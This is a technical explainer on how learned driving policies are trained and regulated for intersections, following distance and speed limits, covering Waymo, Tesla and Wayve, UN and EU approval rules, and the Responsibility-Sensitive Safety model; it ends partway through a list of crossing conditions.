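# Safety of learned driving policies at intersections, in following distance and on speed limits

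## Learned driving policies and the three tasks

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that determines how the vehicle moves. It takes in sensor data and outputs either direct commands, such as a steering angle and an amount of braking, or a planned path for the next few seconds, which other software follows. For a long time engineers wrote this part by hand, but a growing number of developers now train it. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of internal numbers (its parameters) to recorded driving or to experience in a simulator.

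Whatever its origin, a driving policy has to cross intersections that have no traffic lights, stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead, and obey the speed limit. The same few equations of motion govern all three tasks, but evidence of safety is much easier to get for some than for others.

### What goes in and what comes out

A learned driving policy receives camera images and, on many vehicles, data from radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It also receives the vehicle's speed, a route and often a detailed map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the Alphabet-owned robotaxi company combines these inputs. One network component combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and learned numerical summaries. A second, slower component, a vision-language model that handles both images and text, interprets rare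 scenes such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate candidate paths for the car.

Tesla describes its driving system as a single network. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in a post covered by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that training corrections flow through the whole system, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. The London company Wayve describes a similar design. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agreed with the summary that sensor data goes in, motion comes out, and a gigantic neural network sits in the middle.

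People in the industry call this "end-to-end" driving, a label that causes some confusion. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that the term describes a way of training, not an architecture. A system can have several distinct modules and still learn end to end, as Waymo's does, as long as the error signal passes back through all of them.

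### Training by imitation and by reward

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of people driving. For each moment in a recording, the network takes the sensor data and outputs a driving action. A training program measures the difference between that action and what the human did next, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. After millions of clips, the network drives roughly as the people in the recordings did, without anyone having to state a rule about following distance. If the drivers kept two seconds behind the car ahead, the network will tend to do so too, and if they habitually drove 8 km/h over the limit, it will tend to do that as well unless someone filters the data.

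Elluswamy presents this copying of human judgement as a strength. A network can learn from people when it is reasonable to steer around a puddle or borrow an empty oncoming lane, and rules for these decisions are hard to write down. The argument is good for such cases but weaker for speed limits, where the law gives a number and many drivers ignore it.

Another weakness of imitation is drift. Good drivers seldom get into bad positions, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A policy that makes a small error can end up in a situation its training data barely covers, where it is likely to make a larger error.

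Reinforcement learning trains the policy on a score instead of a recording. The policy drives in a simulator, a program adds or subtracts points, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total. Suppose a designer subtracts 100 points for a collision and 0.1 points for each second of waiting at a junction, and a perfectly safe gap will open in ten seconds. Waiting loses 1 point. Going now loses, on average, 100 points times the probability of a crash, so the highest-scoring policy goes whenever that probability is below 1 percent. A human who accepted that risk at every junction would soon crash. The policy has learned what the designer's scoring rewards, and the fault is that the penalty for a collision is too small.

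Companies combine these methods. Waymo trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, helped by a separate model, the Critic, that grades driving. The Critic also flags poor driving on real trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in the simulator before release. The company once relied heavily on human driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds the mileage in that data. Wayve began reinforcement learning in 2018 inside a learned simulator that produced road images of 30 by 3 pixels. The simulator's current successor, GAIA, generates views from several cameras at once. Tesla relies on its customers' cars. Elluswamy says they produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which the company selects the most useful clips.

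### What changes when nobody writes the rule

A hand-written planner might contain a rule that the car may enter a junction only if no crossing vehicle will arrive within six seconds. An engineer or regulator can find that rule, debate whether six seconds is right, and change it. A learned policy may behave as though it had such a threshold, but the threshold is implicit in its parameters and could shift with rain, darkness or the type of vehicle approaching. Finding the threshold and how it shifts requires testing the policy repeatedly in varied conditions.

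According to Tesla's 2024 release notes, quoted by Teslarati, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving. Elluswamy has conceded that the older, modular code was much easier to debug, but he said that "codifying human values was really difficult". Norihiko Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, made a similar argument, saying that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Shirouzu also reported that Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a people mover in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced available but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

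Kendall responds to such worries that engineers now have good tools for studying these networks, and that it is naive to expect to trace an outcome to a single line of code in any complex intelligent machine. He may well be right, but the case for safety then has to rest on observed behaviour. The older approach did not guarantee safety either, since a flawless rule about crossing vehicles does not help if the car fails to detect the vehicle. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he would not call either technology safer than the other.

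### Which vehicles on the road use them

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the vehicle controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. Both levels are driver assistance, because a human must watch the road throughout and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while engaged. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within a defined area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the vehicle, not how well the software drives or whether it was trained.

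Tesla's case shows why that matters, because its two driving products use closely related policies but have different arrangements for catching their mistakes. The first, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is for car owners and had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, according to Su Yang (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent report on the company's quarterly results. Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* tells drivers that they must supervise actively and are responsible for the car's speed at all times. It names no SAE level, but those terms fit Level 2. The second product is a robotaxi service. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised service in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, and service with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of September the robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million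 km without human supervision, Su reports. Tesla's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025) announced that version 14 of FSD would bring a large portion of the robotaxi model to customers.

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Wayve is at an earlier stage, having announced rides on Uber's network in London with a human still behind the wheel (Wayve, 2026; CBS News, *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026). Shirouzu writes that many other developers now use at least some end-to-end learning.

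The companies differ more over whether a separate component should check the policy's output. A safety filter inspects each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks a stated constraint, and Waymo has something close to one. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent onboard layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

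The makeup of this layer is less clear. Shirouzu describes Waymo as keeping conventional rules-based code and maps alongside its learned driving, whereas Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. If the layer is partly learned, it needs testing for the same reasons the policy does. Waymo's two posts do not give the layer's exact constraints, how often it intervenes, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

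Kendall is sceptical of such hybrids, which he thinks often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost. But Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", for which Understanding AI could find no published details, and Reuters reports that the company's driving engine produces a safety map and identifies safe paths. Elluswamy's account of Tesla's system, as Teslarati relays it, covers tools for interpreting the network and a learned simulator for testing it, but no separate onboard checker. Tesla's public descriptions are not entirely consistent. Its recruiting page, *AI & Robotics*, still refers to 48 networks and to algorithms that plan trajectories, which may be old text. Understanding AI suspects that both Tesla and Wayve play down how modular their systems are, because investors like the simpler story.

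### Gaps, distances and limits

An unsignalised intersection has no traffic lights, so drivers follow stop or yield signs or, where there are no signs, general right-of-way rules. A car that has to give way must estimate when each approaching vehicle will arrive and how long it will itself take to get clear. To cross a two-lane road, it must travel about 12 m, including its own length, which takes about 3.5 seconds if it starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s². Often the car cannot see far enough to make these estimates. Kendall describes a Wayve car that nudged forward at a corner where its view was blocked until it could see, then completed its turn.

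Following another vehicle safely means leaving enough room to stop if it brakes. Engineers use two measures of following distance, and one can indicate danger when the other does not. Time headway is the gap divided by one's own speed, so a 28 m gap at 50 km/h is a headway of 2 seconds. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Two cars travelling 5 m apart, both at 100 km/h, have no defined time to collision because the gap is not closing. But their headway is 0.18 seconds, and any firm braking by the first car will probably cause a crash.

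The speed task is less simple than it looks, because the limit changes with signs, roadworks, the time of day and, near schools, the hours when children arrive and leave. The car must also know the limit in advance. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 31 m, so a policy that reacts only on passing the sign will already be speeding.

Speed also matters for the other tasks because it affects stopping distance. A vehicle moving at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. With a reaction time of 1 second and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 13.9 m before the brakes act and 13.8 m while braking, so it stops in about 28 m. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), it covers 16.7 m before braking, which leaves about 11 m of those 28. After braking over that distance, its speed is still √(16.7² − 2 × 7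 × 11), or 11.1 m/s, so it would hit an obstacle at 40 km/h at the point where the slower car stops.

Quicker reactions help less than one might expect. With a reaction time of half a second, the 50 km/h car stops in about 21 m, and the 60 km/h car is still travelling at 37 km/h at that point. The difference is starker in the school case, even with the original 1-second reaction time: a car at 30 km/h stops in just over 13 m, and a car at 50 km/h has not yet begun to brake at that distance.

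A policy that speeds also makes its following distance and its junctions more dangerous, even if nothing else about its driving changes. At 60 km/h instead of 50, a 28 m following gap gives 1.7 seconds of headway instead of 2. If the vehicle in front hits something and stops instantly, the follower strikes it at 40 km/h, whereas at 50 km/h it would just have stopped in time. At the junction, a car 50 m away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, which barely leaves time for another car to complete the 3.5-second crossing. At 60 km/h it arrives in 3.0 seconds, while the crossing car is still in its path.

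### What a test can observe

The two basic tests of a policy are open-loop and closed-loop. An open-loop test feeds the policy recorded sensor data and compares its output with what the recorded driver did. The policy's actions don't affect what it sees next, as they would in a closed-loop test. If a policy steers 10 cm too far left every half second, each error looks harmless in an open-loop test, because the next frame puts the car back where the human driver had it. In a closed-loop test, the uncorrected errors add up to 2 m after ten seconds, which puts the car in the next lane.

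Log replay lies between the two. It is a simulation in which the tested car moves freely while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Waymo's 2026 post calls replaying recorded data "open-loop simulation", so comparing sources requires care with the terms. Waymo's criticism of the method is still fair, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the tested car.

A log of the car's speed and position is enough to show a speeding violation when compared with the limit in force at that place and time. Establishing the correct limit can be tedious around schools and roadworks, but the check does not depend on how other drivers would have behaved.

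A log also records following distance, but not whether the distance was safe, which depends on how hard each vehicle could have braked. For two cars at 50 km/h and a 1-second reaction time, a gap of 14 m is enough if both brake at 7 m/s². The gap must be 19 m if the rear car manages only 5 m/s², and 28 m if the rear car brakes at 7 m/s² but the front car stops instantly. Formal models such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, fix these assumptions in advance, so whether a recorded gap counts as safe depends on the values chosen.

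Intersections are even harder to assess from logs. Suppose a log shows a car pulling out and an approaching driver slowing from 50 to 35 km/h, with no collision. That driver may have been courteous, or may have prevented a crash that a less attentive driver would have had. The log doesn't show how a less attentive driver would have reacted. Log replay can't show this either, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the tested policy. If the original car waited and the policy goes, the recorded traffic continues at full speed, where a real driver might have braked.

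## What laws and approval standards require

Automated vehicles are subject to both traffic law and approval rules. Traffic law governs when a driver must give way and how fast they may go. Approval rules set conditions that a type of vehicle must meet before anyone may sell it, and they contain most of the figures relevant to a driving policy.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) separates specific requirements, such as a minimum following distance, from general ones, such as a duty to avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Specific requirements are much easier to check because a tester can mark them pass or fail, whereas for general ones someone must first work out which collisions a good driver could have prevented. Regulators have set detailed numerical requirements for following distance and a few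 for intersections, but for speed they mostly refer to the local limit.

### Following distance

The most exact rule is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive without supervision on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, mostly motorways. The original version capped them at 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but a system that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

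Up to 60 km/h, the minimum distance is the vehicle's own speed in metres per second multiplied by a minimum time gap:

d_min = v × t_front

| Speed (km/h) | Time gap, cars and vans (s) | Distance (m) | Time gap, buses and trucks (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
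| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

From 10 km/h upwards, the time gap for cars is one second plus 0.01 seconds for every km/h of speed. Time gaps for speeds between the table's rows come from linear interpolation. At very low speeds, a car must still leave at least 2 m, and a bus or truck at least 2.4 m.

The stopping-distance equation shows how much protection these figures give. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, 20.8 m apart, and the first brakes at 9 m/s² while the second manages only 6 m/s². The first stops in 10.7 m and the second needs 16.1 m of braking, so the second has 15.4 m, or 1.1 seconds, to react. An automated system should manage that easily. If the first car hits something and stops instantly, a half-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s² would only just stop the second in time.

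The regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. A car with worn tyres or a slow-reacting policy may therefore have to leave more room than the minimum in the table.

Above 60 km/h the table no longer applies, and the system must keep whatever minimum distance the country's traffic rules set. If those rules require only a "sufficient" distance, there is no specific figure to check the system against. This matters because a car at 130 km/h needs about 129 m to stop, even with a 1-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s².

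A vehicle that cuts in can break the minimum distance through no fault of the automated car. The system must then restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. It must also avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. Braking at 6 m/s² removes that difference while the gap shrinks by v_rel²/12, and dividing by v_rel turns this distance into the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before full braking. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, and the rule applies only if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. For a difference of 30 km/h the threshold is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. If the other car cuts in any closer, the system must still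 reduce the risk, but the regulation does not demand that it avoid the crash.

Driverless cars in the European Union come under a different regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and automated parking. Its cut-in rule has the same structure but allows less delay, so the threshold at a 30 km/h speed difference falls to 0.94 seconds. It has no table for ordinary following, but the vehicle must "maintain appropriate distances from other road users" and must not hit a leading vehicle that brakes fully. The best-known numbers in this area thus apply to motorway systems in slow traffic, and the approval rules set no minimum headway for a robotaxi in a European city.

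### Turning and crossing

National traffic rules determine who goes first at an intersection without traffic lights, and the EU regulation requires the vehicle to follow them. National rules seldom specify how large a gap the vehicle needs, so the regulation sets parameters that apply when there is no more specific traffic rule and the road is dry and in good condition.

Under the regulation, traffic with priority should not have to slow down for the automated vehicle. For cases where it does, the regulation sets a minimum time to collision. When the automated vehicle crosses another vehicle's path, the other vehicle's time to collision with the crossing point must never fall below a threshold. This threshold depends on the other vehicle's speed, a fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a fixed maximum deceleration of 3 m/s², which is moderate braking. A similar threshold protects traffic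 approaching from behind when the automated vehicle turns into a road.

With those two values, a driver travelling at v m/s can stop before the crossing point if it is at least 1.5 + v/(2 × 3) seconds away at the current speed. This is 3.8 seconds, or 53 m, at 50 km/h and 4.3 seconds, or 71 m, at 60 km/h. By this measure, the car in the earlier example, 50 m away at 50 km/h, is too close, even though the crossing car would just have cleared its path.

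The required gap depends on when the time to collision is measured. If 3.8 seconds must remain when the automated car pulls out, a 53 m gap is enough. But the regulation uses the word "never", which suggests that 3.8 seconds must still remain when the car has finished crossing. If crossing takes 3.5 seconds, the gap at the start would then have to be 7.3 seconds, or about 100 m. A policy trained to the first reading would enter gaps about half as long as a policy trained to the second.

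A manufacturer may also depart from these values if it documents its own assumptions, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and supports those assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. It replaced the diagram of the turning and crossing cases but did not change the reaction time or deceleration. Most of the amendment concerns automated parking, for which it introduces a speed cap of 30 km/h and a basic test in which the automated vehicle must give way to another vehicle that has right of way and reaches the junction at about the same time.

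The 2022 regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that the tests still concentrated on encounters with other vehicles, which was not enough for a rule that covers city streets.

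### Speed limits and who answers for a breach

Neither UN Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation allows an automated driving system to exceed the speed limit. The UN regulation requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in, and the EU regulation adds that it must "respect speed limitations applicable to the vehicle". The speed provisions make no exception for keeping up with traffic or finishing an overtaking manoeuvre. This omission looks deliberate, since the EU regulation does allow exceptions elsewhere, such as letting vehicles with standing passengers exceed their acceleration limits in an emergency.

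Under UN rules, an automated car that is about to change lanes and detects no vehicle behind it must plan for one just beyond its sensor range, travelling 30 km/h over the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. A driving policy that learned to imitate drivers who speed like this would break the speed limit itself.

Evidence of a breach may be hard to find, even though the rule is simple. The EU regulation's list of events that a vehicle must record includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres and lane changes, but not speeding or close following.

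Approval law does not determine who pays a traffic fine. The European Commission's text makes the manufacturer responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, but leaves member states to regulate the use of vehicles in traffic. With driver assistance, the human is still the driver and pays the fine, but when a vehicle has no driver, the police have no one to ticket.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from July 2026 when a car breaks a traffic rule with its automated system engaged. The notice also goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the company's permit. A notice is not a fine, so its deterrent effect depends on what the department does with it. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way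 the car drives itself and makes an authorised company answerable to the regulator.

### The rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two broader instruments, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, on 24 June 2026 (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They have much the same content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type and other countries recognise the approval. Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

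The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both apply from SAE Level 3 upwards. The manufacturer must show in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Neither regulation is built around fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles after sale.

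Automated vehicles must still obey traffic law. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists compliance with traffic rules among the performance requirements, along with avoiding collisions and responding properly to normal, critical and failure situations. Speed limits and right of way therefore remain matters of national law, so a vehicle must adapt its behaviour when it crosses a border.

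Approval rules also restrict learning in use, because an approval applies to particular software. UN Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both define identification numbers for approved software, and the EU regulation requires that each recorded event can be matched to the version that was running. If a policy adjusted its own parameters between trips, the number would no longer identify the behaviour the authority assessed. A developer can retrain a policy centrally and send it out as an update, but must then follow the procedures for software updates.

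Reports differ on when the new regulation takes effect. UN News (2026) wrote in June that it should enter into force in about a month. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object to Regulation 185. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, describes a procedure in which a vote establishes the regulation. Each country must then start its own process to adopt all or part of it, and a country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing. Manufacturers do not have to comply until a national law requires it.

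### Testing the careful driver

The new rules depend heavily on a hypothetical competent and careful driver. To decide whether that driver would have avoided a crash, someone has to specify how quickly the driver notices danger and how hard he or she brakes. UN Regulation 157 provides two computer models as guidance.

The first, the competent and careful driver model, does not react to another car until that car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds, but then severely, at up to 7.6 m/s². The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

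Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used data from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving for two years. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the 685 recorded cut-in events and kept 51, of which Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 in enough detail. In each, another car moved abruptly into the volunteer's lane and the volunteer braked in time.

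The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from each event, kept the car at constant speed and let each model take over. The other car repeated its recorded movements. When the volunteer's car did not react, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
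| Median difference | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The model that is supposed to represent a careful driver crashed in three situations that ordinary drivers had survived. In all three, another car moved sideways quickly. The model brakes only after fixed delays, so a faster car gets further into the model's lane before braking starts. If a car 1.8 m wide drifts across from the middle of a 3.5 m lane at 1 m/s, it is about 0.7 m over the line when the model starts to brake. At 2 m/s, the whole car is already in the model's lane. A human driver sees how fast the car is moving sideways and reacts sooner.

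By contrast, the Fuzzy Safety Model sometimes brakes too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. A real car that drove like this would often slow down when nearby cars drifted harmlessly.

Thirty-eight events is a small sample, and the way they were selected makes the comparison a little unfair. The humans had no crashes because the researchers used only near-crashes, though this probably matters less than it seems because only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. The sample also excluded drivers who steered away and those whose distraction had contributed to the event, and it provides no evidence about intersections. However, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the US, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was average or somewhat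 worse. A careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did, which makes the first model's delay look worse.

The choice of model can determine whether a car is approved. If an automated car hits a vehicle that cut in quickly, the crash may count as unpreventable under the first model but preventable under the second. Regulation 185 does not specify which model to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposed explanation of the standard that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. The document also summarises a British proposal of May 2026 that would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a description of good behaviour.

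### Why regulators prefer general duties

*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticized the draft EU rules for not defining "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front, "cautious with right of way" or "harsh braking". Different developers could interpret these phrases very differently. The paper instead proposed a formula for minimum distance from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model.

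The final regulation gives numbers for turning and crossing, but its phrase "appropriate distances" is no more precise than "sufficient space". Official guidance has not clarified it. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) offers no guidance on the paragraphs about driving in normal traffic.

The recitals to the EU regulation state that automated driving systems are so complex that the manufacturer's own documentation needs to supplement performance requirements and tests. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The carmakers' association OICA welcomed the result because it could work under both treaties and their different certification systems. General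 duties also have the advantage of covering situations that nobody thought to list, which matters because a learned policy that does well on published tests may still do badly elsewhere.

These arguments are stronger for intersections than for following distance. The right gap at a junction depends on visibility, road layout and what the other driver seems about to do, so any fixed number will sometimes be wrong. For following distance, UN Regulation 157 has had a usable minimum for years, and a rule could combine such a minimum with a general duty to keep more distance when conditions require it. China also seems to want more detail, as its representative said that the national regulation would add more specific provisions to the global text.

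General duties also leave manufacturers a lot of discretion over what counts as safe enough. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them against comparable transport services. The regulation's only example is one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 km/h, that is one death per 300 million km. Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly that distance in total by August 2026, so no company could check such a rate on the road before its first approval.

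## Mathematical models of safe driving and what they prove

Phrases such as "appropriate distances" resemble the older legal idea of a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) tried to turn that duty into equations. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines how much room two road users need and what each must do once they have less. They wanted a model they could prove things about because they doubted that test mileage or simulation could show a car to be safe enough.

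RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but it can't keep the car out of every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on every side and can't stop one of them from steering into it.

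RSS limits acceleration and braking at each moment, and a driving policy may do anything within those limits, whether engineers wrote it or trained it. Developers can therefore use RSS as a safety filter on a learned policy.

### The minimum following distance

Take two cars in one lane, neither of which ever rolls backwards. The rear car needs a gap that is long enough in the worst case. In that case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and during that moment it happens to be accelerating as hard as it can. It then brakes, but only at a rate it can guarantee. The calculation needs six quantities:

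- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars when the front car starts to brake
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a_accel, the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time
- b_min, the braking that the rear car can guarantee
- b_max, the hardest braking expected of the front car

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_accel. By the stopping-distance equation, it then needs another (v_r + ρ a_accel)²/(2 b_min) to brake to a halt. The front car, meanwhile, moves forward by v_f²/(2 b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

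d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 8.6 m while responding, reaches 17.7 m/s, and then covers 39.0 m while braking. The front car stops in 17.4 m. The minimum gap is therefore 8.6 + 39.0 − 17.4, or about 30.2 m. If the rear car can guarantee 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 26.0 m and the minimum gap to about 17.2 m.

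| Speed of both cars (km/h) | RSS, guaranteed braking 4 m/s² (m) | RSS, guaranteed braking 6 m/s² (m) | UN Regulation 157, cars (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 50 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 20.8 |
| 60 | 30.2 | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| 130 | 109 | 52 | no figure |

At 60 km/h, one of these calculations requires 3.5 m more than the legal minimum of 26.7 m, and the other requires 9.5 m less. They differ only in how hard they assume the rear car can brake. A car with good tyres can brake at well over 6 m/s² on dry asphalt but at less than 4 m/s² on packed snow, so a legal distance that is more than enough on a dry road can be too short in winter.

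The UN table also uses only the automated car's speed, whereas RSS uses the speeds of both cars. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h behind a car at 40 km/h, the RSS minimum with 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking rises to about 40 m, but the figure in the UN table stays at 26.7 m. To cover this case, the regulation has to rely on its separate requirement that the automated car not hit a leading vehicle that brakes fully.

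### Responding when the gap is too short

A car that keeps the minimum distance at one moment may not keep it at the next, so RSS adds a "proper response". When the gap first becomes too short, the rear car may continue as before for the response time ρ, as long as its acceleration does not exceed a_accel. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is long enough again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is long enough.

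The safety proof works by induction over time. The gap is safe at the start, and no collision can happen while it stays safe. If it becomes too short, then at the moment this begins it still equals d_min, which by definition leaves room for the rear car to respond late and brake weakly. The proper response therefore either restores a safe gap or stops the rear car without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

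RSS also defines a minimum sideways gap in much the same way, by supposing that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. Two cars are in danger only if the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both too short. Cars driving side by side have no lengthwise gap, so they are in danger once one drifts over and makes the sideways gap too short. The response depends on whichever gap became too short last, so in this case the cars must stop moving sideways but need not brake.

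Each car works out its response to every other car separately and then follows the strictest limit. This takes little computation, but it works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose definitions that never require contradictory actions. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Crossing another vehicle's route

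At a junction these definitions go wrong if applied directly. From the point of view of a driver on the main road, a car approaching on a side street is moving sideways at great speed. The driver would have to brake for it even if it were about to stop at a stop sign. RSS solves this by giving each route through the junction a priority, taken from signs, signals or general right-of-way rules. Two cars on crossing routes are then at a safe distance if any one of the following conditions holds:

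1. Every car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, even if it first accelerates through its response time and then brakes only at its guaranteed rate.
2. One car is ahead of the other, meaning closer to the area the routes share, and if it brakes as hard as it can, the other car can still stop behind it.
3. For every point that both routes cover, the times at which one car could arrive there do not overlap with the times at which the other could.

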